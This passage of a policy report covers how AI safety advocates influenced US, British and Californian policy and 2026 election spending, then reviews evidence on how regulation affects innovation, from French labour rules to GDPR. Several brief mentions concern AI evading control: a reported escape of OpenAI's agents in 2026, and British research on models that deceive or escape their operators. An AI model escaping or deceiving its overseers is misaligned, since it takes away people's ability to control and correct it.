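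The last row combines two of the six. The order covered most of Alstott's subjects, but it usually called for a report where he wanted a duty, and it left out the power to hold back a model. It also set a higher threshold for a large cluster, 10^20 operations per second. A leading AI chip of the time performed about 10^15, so a cluster needed roughly 100,000 chips to qualify, ten times Alstott's figure.

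RAND's part in drafting the order is unusually well documented. Cruz cites *Politico*'s finding that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on the safety and security section. RAND's spokesperson said only that it had made initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz was hostile to RAND, and much of his letter accuses it of helping to censor social media, but even by RAND's own account, some of the order began as its suggestions. Matheny told employees shortly before the signing that RAND's analyses had "informed" a key executive action, according to the Washington Examiner.

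Some of those employees feared that RAND had become a vehicle for effective altruism after taking Open Philanthropy's money, which Cruz put at $16 million in 2023. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023) describes their concerns in an interview with the *Politico* reporter Brendan Bordelon, who had obtained a recording of a staff meeting. RAND replied that the money did not affect its recommendations. Bordelon was more concerned that so much money from one source made it hard for sceptics in other think tanks to speak up.

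Biden would almost certainly have signed some order without RAND. The Center for American Progress (2023), a think tank close to the Democrats, had asked for one "immediately", mainly to govern how federal agencies use AI. Other groups had also recommended measures for frontier models, including the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in its *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (2023). But CNAS, like RAND, has received Open Philanthropy grants, so it is a poor example of an independent source for the same ideas.

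RAND therefore probably changed the part of the order on frontier models, but not the decision to issue the order or its many pages on civil rights, workers and government use. The reporting duties lasted less than fifteen months, until Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but the threshold of 10^26 operations is now in the laws of California and New York.

### Chip exports to China

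In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Matheny had worked in the White House until that June, and had brought in Ben Buchanan to help write AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner. Semafor later called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of Biden's chip restrictions. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had complied with all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

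His role is clear enough, but the policy had other powerful supporters. National security hawks wanted to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military whether or not AI might escape human control. In 2020 the first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American technology. In 2021 a national commission on AI called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Matheny sat on that commission, which makes it harder to separate the safety researchers from the hawks.

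Some critics on the left think the influence ran the other way. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accuses think tanks linked to the movement of pushing the White House into a hawkish policy by presenting AI as an arms race. Matheny did favour the controls. He told senators that a verifiable international pause on AI would be "close to impossible" and that the controls could at least delay China's access to powerful chips (Defense Daily). But officials who already saw China as a military rival didn't need effective altruists to persuade them.

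Buchanan and Matheny probably affected the design and timing of the controls, but there is little reason to think that the United States would have kept selling its best chips to China without their involvement. Buchanan is a cybersecurity scholar, and he counts as a safety researcher only under the broad definition, which is based on who funds the work.

The evidence is weaker for the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced in August 2025. The bill would have given American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best AI chips. Banks's office had hosted a Horizon fellow, and during that time it worked with Elizabeth Warren's office on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks's office didn't reply when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

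According to Horizon's own profiles, one fellow supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. None of this shows who wrote Banks's bill, and Banks was a well-known China hawk before he had a fellow. Comparing offices that had fellows with similar offices that applied but didn't get one would be more informative than any single case.

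The bill also failed. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence act, but Nvidia lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final text in December 2025. The Trump administration had already rescinded a later Biden rule that limited chip exports to most of the world, although Anthropic had asked it to keep the controls.

### The British institute

Britain offers the best evidence that safety researchers in government posts changed what a government does, though they changed its research and testing more than its rules.

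Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023 and chose Ian Hogarth to run it in June. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Between the taskforce's announcement and the summit, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government began to speak publicly of existential threats.

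It is hard to say who caused the founding of Britain's testing body. Safety researchers had been calling for governments to test models themselves, and Hogarth agreed with them. But ChatGPT had made AI front-page news, Sunak wanted Britain to lead in something after Brexit, and the companies offered access to their models. Sunak might have set up a testing body for those reasons even if nobody around him had worried about extinction.

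The institute's agenda is easier to attribute to the researchers who joined it. Geoffrey Irving had studied how to supervise very capable models, and the institute took up that subject soon after he joined. In 2025 the institute also began funding outside research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

The American centre kept testing models for national security threats after the people with safety backgrounds had left, so governments apparently want those tests even without such staff. Research on whether models might deceive or escape their operators is much more distinctive of the British institute, and much harder to explain without the people it hired.

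Security officials also have influence at Britain's AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and dropped bias from its remit. Its interim director that autumn was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. When the government founded the institute, it gave it no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

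### California's second attempt

California lets outside groups formally sponsor bills, so their involvement is on the public record. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and one of its sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut their models down, and pay for outside audits. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

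OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi all opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. The legislature passed it anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

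Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended public disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, around these ideas and left out SB 1047's liability and audit requirements. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

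The first bill meets every part of the test. Safety groups proposed it, their sponsorship is on record, and it is hard to see who else would have written it. Polls showed that Californians wanted AI regulated, but public opinion doesn't explain why the bill dealt with catastrophic harm from a few huge models when most state bills on AI dealt with deepfakes, discrimination or chatbots. Company lobbying doesn't explain it either, since most of the companies opposed the bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only in September 2025, after that bill's main terms were in place.

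The veto also led to the expert group, whose report led to SB 53. Without the safety groups, probably none of this would have happened, though their opponents and Newsom's experts decided how strict the law would be. California is strong evidence that the safety movement can change policy. But the sponsors were campaigners with no posts in government, so it is weak evidence about what happens when the movement's members take government jobs.

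### The industry's answer

By 2024 companies had organised against strict rules in Washington too. IBM and Meta led a loose campaign that included Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. Its lobbyists told lawmakers that AI was more a business opportunity than a mortal danger, and that strict rules would let China take America's lead.

Some lawmakers changed their tone. Representative Ted Lieu said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by frontier systems, but a year later he wanted to know the specific threat before he would legislate. In April 2024 Jay Obernolte called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path" and thought his colleagues had become more realistic about the risks.

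Both men nevertheless introduced bills on advanced AI in July 2026, just after news broke that OpenAI's agents had escaped. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would require audits but no licences, so he hadn't necessarily changed his mind, but the incident may have done more to get these bills introduced than several years of argument by either side. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse (2026) also links that autumn's proposals to recent incidents and the fear that developers might lose control of their models.

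Industry money bought more access than safety money did. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent $50.9 million on direct lobbying, according to a figure from the watchdog Issue One cited in Gadget Review's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms*. Some of that went to lobbying on subjects other than AI, but the total is more than three times Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants to RAND, and lobbyists, unlike RAND, could openly argue for their clients.

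Safety researchers lost most of their influence on federal policy in 2025, when the new administration revoked Biden's order and redirected the testing institute. Opponents of federal deregulation won one large victory in July, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Safety groups campaigned against the ban, but so did governors, child-safety advocates and musicians, and the margin was too wide to depend on any one of them. In December Trump targeted state AI laws by executive order instead.

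The industry does well on the same test. Its clearest case is Trump's retreat in 2026 from reviewing frontier models before release, and few safety researchers can point to one as clear. Officials had already drawn up a stronger version of the order. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly joined Sacks in lobbying Trump against it, according to the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, and soon afterward the text changed in the direction they wanted.

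Yet one of the harshest federal measures against an AI company came from officials with no sympathy for the safety movement. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take down its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described this as effectively a licensing regime that could extend to other labs. The administration Sacks had advised came closest to creating the "permissioning regime" he had warned safety advocates would bring in. The Brennan Center, a legal institute, called the security reasons for the controls "vaguely specified" and raised the possibility that Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon had played a part.

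### Bills in Congress

By late November 2026, none of the main federal bills on frontier AI had passed. ethanelasky lists the FRONTIER Act, Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, an incident-reporting bill, and a security bill from Senators Mark Warner and Brian Schatz. A draft from Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune had stalled by September. Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would override state laws, and ethanelasky counts it as opposed to safety. Only a bill from Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, goes much further than California has.

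If safety advisers had captured Congress, at least one of these bills would presumably have become law. But Congress passes few bills on anything, and a Senate minority can block most of them, so the lack of a law doesn't prove that fellows had no effect on the drafts. ethanelasky thinks a bipartisan safety bill might pass in the next Congress and that its wording is still open, so staff may have more influence in 2027 than they have had so far.

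### The 2026 elections

Both sides also tried to change who sits in Congress, mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. In April it said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. Brockman then withdrew a planned second gift, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff.

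*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, said he started giving because he feared industry money would scare politicians into silence. The largest group, Public First, gets much of its money from Anthropic, so commercial rivalry is another possible motive. Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, told NPR that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)).

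Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives a total of $79 million for all AI super PACs. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, uses another tracker and gives $72.3 million. On that count, the industry side spent $27.9 million and its opponents spent $44.4 million, although the industry side raised more. Leading the Future also routed over $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to an *Intercept* analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), so the direct figures may leave out some of its activity.

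The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. The industry-backed Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who agreed with him on AI safety and had also campaigned on it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*).

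Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, sorted the November results by network:

| Network | Main sources of money | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Technology investors, the Brockmans | Lost all three competitive races it chose; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | All 11 targets lost |

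The midterm results could be read as a verdict on AI. Voters also went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and in an NBC exit poll 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. In *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them*, Landymore (2026) describes with some scorn how industry insiders deny that the results were a repudiation.

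The insiders have a point about the candidates, at least, because party explains these results far better than AI policy does. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and most of the 11 targets were Republicans. Public First's own slate is the best check, because it included candidates of both parties, backed for the same reason. If voters had been choosing on AI safety, its Republicans should have done well too. In Florida's 25th district, Public First backed a Republican and Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won.

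Win rates can also mislead because a committee can build a good record by giving to candidates who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that the largest cryptocurrency network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also gave mostly to likely winners in the general election, so its wins are little evidence that its support helped. Its three losses are too few to show that its support hurt anyone.

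The ballot measures are better evidence of what voters think, but they concern data centres, which people oppose because of electricity bills, water and noise as well as AI. A vote to block a data centre in Ohio therefore doesn't show what the voter thinks about audits of frontier models.

The losses may still affect policy by making politicians less afraid to oppose Leading the Future. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency committees' power in Congress comes from members' belief that opposing them is dangerous. If so, Leading the Future needed members to believe the same about it, but the South Carolina Senate candidate it spent $4.8 million supporting, its largest general-election expense, lost. It has just over $20 million left and says it will campaign again in 2028. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a House seat with Public First's support and from January will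 be able to vote on a federal bill.

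## How regulation affects innovation in other industries

Laws on frontier models are too new to have produced much data, so both sides in the AI debate cite evidence from older rules. That evidence is mixed. French labour rules that apply to firms with at least 50 employees seem to have reduced innovation, though the loss was mainly in minor improvements. Environmental rules have usually led firms to invent more clean technology without clearly making them more productive. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) eased approval for some established medical devices, patenting rose sharply and many new firms entered the market.

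### How a rule can slow innovation or help it

The most obvious way regulation hinders innovation is by diverting money and staff from research to compliance. An engineer who spends a month preparing documents for a regulator can't spend that month designing the next product.

Approval delays also do damage, because a finished product earns nothing while it waits and may lose part of its profitable life if competitors catch up. The firm still has to pay salaries, which is hardest for a start-up that depends on investors' money. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage device companies. They put the average cost of the FDA's intermediate approval route at $24 million, with a delay of ten months, and the cost of its strictest route at $75 million. These figures may be too high, since companies have some reason to overstate their own regulatory costs.

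As in the bootleggers and Baptists model, the fixed costs of regulation can help large firms because they burden small firms most. *Regulation and Innovation* (Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah, 2025), a review commissioned by the British innovation agency, describes Thomas's 1990 study of drug regulation. Thomas found that research productivity fell at smaller drug companies, while larger ones gained because they had less competition.

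Uncertainty about future rules can also discourage firms from investing in research. A company can't get its research money back if a new rule makes the product unsellable, so it may do better to wait until the rules are clear. But it is unclear in theory how strong this effect is. Keum (2020) points out that research also gives a firm the chance to profit from future opportunities, and that chance is worth more when the future is volatile. Short-term uncertainty may also matter little to a project that will take ten years to pay off.

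Rules can help innovation too, partly by creating trust. Buyers who can't judge whether a new product is safe may avoid it until someone credible has checked it. In *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, Meyers and de Streel (2026) argue that Europe's product safety regime has improved the reputation of European medical and industrial equipment around the world. (Amazon, Microsoft and several public regulators supported their project.)

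Common standards help when firms would otherwise wait for each other. In the early 1990s the EU required mobile networks to use one standard, GSM, while American companies backed several competing ones. Nokia and Ericsson, which had helped develop GSM, could then build for a whole continent and became world leaders. But a regulator that chooses a standard too early may commit an industry to an inferior technology.

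A rule can also redirect research. Carbon prices made polluting methods more expensive, which gave firms a reason to develop cleaner ones. Meyers and de Streel stress that this worked because firms could see alternatives, such as renewable energy and electrification. Without such alternatives, a carbon price would have been little more than a tax. Finally, some rules open markets. Telephone monopolies once controlled which devices customers could connect to their lines, and the rules that ended this control made room for new services, eventually including the internet.

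### One fixed cost, two firms

Suppose a rule costs every AI developer $600,000 a year for compliance staff, legal advice and an outside audit. Two firms each spend a fifth of their revenue on research:

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $5 million | $5 billion |
| Research budget | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Compliance cost | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 12% | 0.012% |
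| Cost as a share of research budget | 60% | 0.06% |

If a researcher costs $200,000 a year and both firms take the money from research, the small firm loses three of its five researchers, while the large firm loses three of its 5,000. A large firm has more products to document, so it would pay more, but probably not a thousand times more.

Legislators often respond by exempting small firms, but this discourages firms just below the threshold from growing. Suppose the rule applies only to firms with revenue above $10 million, and that firms keep 10% of revenue as profit before compliance costs. A firm with revenue of $9.9 million makes $990,000. If it grows to $10.1 million, it makes $1.01 million, pays $600,000 for compliance, and keeps $410,000. Its revenue would have to reach $15.9 million for it to make as much profit as before. A new product that would bring in $3 million a year in revenue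 is therefore not worth launching, even if it costs nothing to develop.

This problem nearly disappears when the threshold is high compared with the cost. The heavier duties in California and New York begin at $500 million in revenue, and a firm of that size would need to grow by only $6 million to cover the same $600,000.

### French firms just below 50 employees

French labour law has a threshold of this kind. A firm that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee, and appoint a union representative, among other duties. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studies how this threshold affects patenting. It matches patents to tax records from 1994 to 2007 for 182,347 firms, each with 10 to 100 employees when it entered the data.

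Larger firms were more likely to have a patent. But the share of firms with patents dropped among those with just under 50 employees, and above that size it rose more slowly. Firms of different sizes differ in many ways, so this pattern alone doesn't prove much. The same slowdown doesn't seem to appear in British and American data, and neither country adds so many duties at 50 employees, which is some evidence that the duties contribute to it.

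A stronger test is how firms respond to new demand. Aghion and colleagues took manufacturers that exported and measured how much their foreign markets were buying from countries other than France. If China started importing more cars from everyone, a French firm that already sold cars there gained an opportunity it had done nothing to create. Among 20,640 such firms, a 10% increase in market size raised patenting by about 1.1% on average. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less, so they seem to have held back despite having a chance to grow.

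To estimate the effect on the whole economy, the researchers needed a model. In it, a firm is a collection of product lines, each with the same profit and the same number of workers. Research gives the firm a chance of taking another line from a competitor. The labour rules work like a tax, τ, on the profit from every line once the firm has 50 employees. The value of winning one more line, compared with the profit from an untaxed line, then depends on the firm's size:

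- **Well below the threshold:** 1, because the firm pays no tax.
- **Above the threshold:** 1 − τ, because the new line is taxed like the others.
- **One line short of the threshold:** 1 − nτ, where n is the number of lines the firm would then have, because winning this line brings the tax down on all of them.

How strongly firms react depends on how quickly research becomes more expensive as they try to innovate faster. With a value taken from earlier research, the rate of innovation per line is proportional to the square of these amounts. In the data, patenting rose with firm size 0.949 times as steeply above the threshold as below it, so:

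(1 − τ)² = 0.949, which gives τ ≈ 2.6%

The French rules therefore act like a 2.6% tax on profit. In the fitted model, a firm with 50 employees has about 14 product lines. For a firm with 13 lines, a 14th is worth only 1 − 14 × 0.026, or about 0.64 of its normal value. Squaring this gives 0.4, so the firm innovates about 60% less per line than a much smaller firm.

Few firms are that close to the threshold at any time. Most of the estimated loss comes from the many firms beyond it, which innovate slightly less on every line. Altogether, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules reduce innovation in France by 5.7% and annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. They put the loss of welfare at 2.2% of consumption or more. (Their 2021 working paper gave the loss of innovation as 5.4%, which is why both figures circulate.)

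The 5.7% estimate is much less certain than the dip below 50 employees. The 0.949 is the ratio of two slopes, 1.709 (standard error 0.038) and 1.801 (standard error 0.105). The difference between them is smaller than its own standard error of about 0.11. When the researchers simulated this uncertainty, the middle half of their results ranged from a loss of about 1% to one of more than 10%. Different assumptions about the cost of research gave losses from 2.9% to 9.2%. Among exporting manufacturers, which innovate more than other firms, the estimated loss was 14% to 15%.

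The most important inventions apparently weren't affected. When the researchers separated the most cited tenth of patents from the rest, they found the dip below 50 employees almost entirely in the less cited group. They got a similar result when they used software to measure how much a patent's text differed from that of earlier patents. Their explanation is that a firm facing these duties has little reason to make a small improvement that takes it from 49 employees to 51, but a breakthrough could carry it far past the threshold. The most cited patents are rare, though, so a modest effect on them would be hard to detect. Including both kinds of invention in the model lowers the total loss only a little, to 5.3%, because minor improvements are valuable too.

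Other studies of labour law have found mixed effects on innovation. Griffith and Macartney compared the subsidiaries of multinationals across countries and found that strong job protection reduced radical innovation but not minor improvements. Acharya and colleagues found that laws against unfair dismissal increased innovation in American states, perhaps because employees take more risks when they are harder to fire.

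Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that the French estimate leaves out whatever workers gained from the rules. It also concerns labour law, so the 5.7% figure should not be applied to an AI law. The study is more useful as evidence that firms will give up growth to avoid crossing a costly threshold.

### Environmental rules and the Porter hypothesis

In 1991 the business scholar Michael Porter argued that strict environmental rules could make firms more innovative. He and Claas van der Linde developed the idea in 1995, claiming that well-designed rules push firms to find improvements, such as using less energy or wasting less material, that pay for part or all of the cost of compliance.

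Economists might object that firms shouldn't need a law to make them save money. Porter answered that organisations get stuck in their habits and overlook savings until something forces them to look. Later research suggests that his argument holds only where a rule corrects a market failure, for instance when a firm can pollute without paying for the harm.

Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah distinguish three versions of the hypothesis. The weak version holds that environmental rules lead to some innovation. The narrow version adds that flexible rules do this better than rigid ones. The strong version holds that the benefits of the innovation exceed the cost of compliance, so regulated firms end up better off.

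Studies have generally supported the weak version. Kesidou and Wu found that stricter rules in China increased patents for pollution control between 2002 and 2009. But Brunnermeier and Cohen found that extra monitoring gave American manufacturers no additional reason to innovate between 1983 and 1992.

Evidence for the strong version is mixed. Rubashkina, studying European manufacturing from 1997 to 2009, found that environmental regulation increased patenting but did not affect productivity. Some reviews that pool many studies support the strong version, while others call the evidence inconclusive. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. The review is good evidence against predictions that regulation will ruin firms, but it is far from showing that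 regulation makes them richer. Abiri also credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD, though both also had substantial financial support from governments.

Counting green patents can overstate how much a rule increases innovation, because firms may have moved researchers from other work. Kneller and Manderson found signs of this in Britain between 2000 and 2006, when strict environmental rules reduced investment in other kinds of innovation. The shift may still be worthwhile if society badly needs cleaner technology, even if total innovation doesn't rise.

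An AI law could have a similar effect by moving researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. Safety researchers would welcome that shift, which Sacks would see as a drawback. But Meyers and de Streel warn that hardly anyone has tested the Porter hypothesis on digital rules. A regulator can measure carbon emissions and adjust their price, but has no comparable measure for privacy or the risk that an AI system escapes control.

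### Medical devices moved to lighter approval

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Makers of low-risk class I devices generally only have to register their facilities. Makers of class II devices usually have to show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Class III devices need full approval, based on clinical evidence. The agency sometimes moves a whole type of device, such as soft contact lenses, to a lower class.

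Rogers used difference-in-differences to compare device types that the FDA moved between regulatory classes with similar types that it left alone or moved later. The groups had followed similar trends beforehand. He left out moves from class III to class II that companies had asked for, since they might have petitioned just when they had new products ready. Companies also found it hard to predict the agency's own decisions (the one on contact lenses took nearly ten years), which limits how much they could have acted in anticipation.

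| Outcome | From class III to class II | From class II to class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents and new devices | Patent filings and FDA submissions up 140% to 315% | Modest rise in patents |
| Entry by firms new to medical devices | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Prices of procedures using the devices | Little change | Down 32% for outpatient procedures |
| Serious adverse events | Rise too small to distinguish from chance | Significant fall |

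The large percentages partly reflect small starting numbers. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discusses an earlier version of the paper, Fiedler noted that after a move from class III to class II, patents rose by 15 a year from a base of 8, and new devices by 2.3 from a base of 0.5. Even so, a near tripling of patents is a big effect. Rogers found no sign that it spilled over to similar devices. The new patents attracted more citations and were worth more to investors, so firms weren't just filing more trivial ones. Fiedler also found the safety results for these moves somewhat noisy.

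Surprisingly, serious adverse events fell when devices moved to class I. Rogers thinks lawsuits explain much of the drop. A company that had met the FDA's class II requirements could cite this in court as a defence against injured patients. Once the requirements were removed, companies lost that defence and had more reason to prevent injuries. The improvement came mainly from larger firms, which is what this explanation predicts, since a small firm can escape a ruinous judgment by going bankrupt. Safety showed no detectable change in a later round of deregulation, when companies had already lost the defence.

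This is some of the best evidence that strict approval can suppress innovation, and because it concerns safety rules, it is more relevant to AI than the evidence from French labour law. But the devices were established, and doctors and engineers already understood their faults. Rogers expects review before sale to be more valuable when people are still discovering how a product can fail, and warns that lighter rules at that stage may increase risk. A new frontier model is closer to that stage than a familiar contact lens is. His results are a better argument for easing approval as a technology matures than for never requiring it. They also suggest that legislators who remove safety rules should leave companies open to lawsuits.

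### Financial sandboxes and crypto-asset rules

A regulatory sandbox lets selected firms test a new product on real customers under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened the first well-known one in 2016. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the British sandbox, compared with firms that did not enter. But the regulator picked the participants, and investors might have liked the same firms anyway. A sandbox also gives start-ups free advice and publicity, which a law covering thousands of firms can't provide to all of them.

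The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation introduced rules to a market that had few. In *The impact of markets in crypto-assets regulation on venture capital funding*, Soares (2026) used difference-in-differences to compare European cryptocurrency start-ups with firms in California, Hong Kong and Singapore from 2021 to mid-2025. She found that the regulation increased quarterly venture funding by 7% to 9%. Late-stage funding rose by 14% to 17%, while early-stage funding showed no significant change.

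That split fits both the trust argument and the fixed-cost argument. Investors may have felt safer putting money into established firms that could afford to comply, but not into new ones. However, this is a master's thesis about a turbulent period that included the collapse of the exchange FTX. Hong Kong also introduced its own licences for crypto exchanges in 2023, so part of the comparison group had new rules too. The result is a counterexample to the claim that regulation always drives investors away, but it is weak evidence that an AI law would attract them.

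### Strictness, flexibility and uncertainty

Recent reviews disagree about which feature of a rule matters most for innovation. Meyers and de Streel call strictness "perhaps the most important factor". In studies of environmental rules, innovation often rises and then falls as rules get stricter. A very weak rule creates paperwork without changing what firms do, so tightening it can encourage innovation. Past a certain point, further tightening costs more than the innovation is worth, and some firms leave the market.

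They also favour rules that set a goal and let firms decide how to reach it. A carbon price does this well. But a firm told to "manage risks appropriately" can't be sure it has done enough. Meyers and de Streel suggest that regulators publish guidance as a safe harbour, so that any firm that follows it complies, while others remain free to comply in another way. In practice, they say, firms and some regulators treat guidance as the only way to comply, which makes the rules rigid again.

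Timing involves a similar compromise. Firms drop research to meet a deadline that is too short, but may spend the time lobbying for repeal if it is too long. The EU decided to delay parts of the AI Act because technical standards weren't ready, and Meyers and de Streel worry that this will encourage companies to drag out the writing of standards in future.

*Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) goes further, arguing that not knowing what the rules are, or how officials will apply them, is "far more disruptive to innovation than regulation itself". In one of its examples, the first medical device of a new kind spends about a third longer in the FDA's approval process than the ones that follow it, and the gap shrinks when the agency publishes objective guidance.

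*What Affects Innovation More: Policy or Policy Uncertainty?* (Bhattacharya, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to comparing the two. It covers patents in 43 countries from 1976 to 2010. Innovation fell in the year after a national election, most of all for influential patents and in industries that depend on research. On average, it did not differ between left, centre and right governments. The drop also appeared after close presidential elections, whose results firms could not have predicted.

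The study can't show that a strict rule does less harm than an unclear one, although it seems to confirm that uncertainty matters more than policy. It measures policy by the governing party's position and uncertainty by whether there is an election. A left-wing government may subsidise one industry while regulating another, and the effects can cancel out in a national total.

Cong and Howell, in *Policy Uncertainty and Innovation*, come closer to isolating the effect of uncertainty. China's government has occasionally suspended new stock market listings without saying when they would resume, leaving companies that already had approval to wait. These companies innovated less during the delay and for years after they listed. The delay also held up money they were counting on, so the effect isn't due to uncertainty alone. Liang, Lee and Zhu, in *Bright side of being uncertain*, argue that a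 moderate amount of uncertainty can push firms to innovate to survive.

The French and American studies suggest that a clear rule can still be a heavy burden, which weighs against the claim that uncertainty is the main problem. French employers knew what would happen at 50 employees, and many still avoided growing. In the United States, makers of class III devices knew that they needed clinical evidence, yet innovation jumped when the FDA required less of it. Uncertainty probably does harm of its own, but none of these studies compares its effect with that of strictness. That comparison would require a rule whose strictness and clarity changed at different times.

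Attempts to deregulate can also create uncertainty. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen think President Trump's order against state AI laws may itself disrupt innovation. Until the courts or Congress decide which of those laws survive, a developer could spend money complying with a law that is later struck down, or ignore one that turns out to be valid.

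## What European privacy law did to digital firms

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a closer precedent for AI law than French works councils or contact lenses, because it governs software firms and leaves them to work out much of what it requires. Economists have studied it more than any other digital rule. They have found fewer new apps, less American investment in European start-ups and less stored data. But it is hard to find unaffected firms to compare against, and some of the best-known figures rest on doubtful comparisons.

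### What the GDPR demands

The EU passed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers firms based in the EU and firms elsewhere that offer goods or services to people there, more than 20 million in all. Personal data means anything that relates to an identifiable person, including an email address. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) lists the main duties. Firms need a legal ground for using personal data, such as the person's consent. They must secure the data, keep records of how they use it, report breaches promptly, and correct, delete or transfer it on request. Many must also appoint a data protection officer and write impact assessments. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger.

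The law seems to have cut online tracking by about 15%. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) counted trackers, software that follows visitors around the web. Sites subject to the GDPR had an average of 22.8 trackers afterwards, compared with the 26.7 they would have had if they had followed the same trend as other sites.

Websites may have lost business as a result. A systematic review, *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), cites Goldberg and colleagues, who found that page views and online sales in Adobe's data fell by 12%. Some of that drop could come from visitors who still used the sites but refused to be tracked.

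### Apps that vanished and apps that never appeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps normally disappeared each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect. By the end of 2018 the store had lost about a third of its apps. The number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

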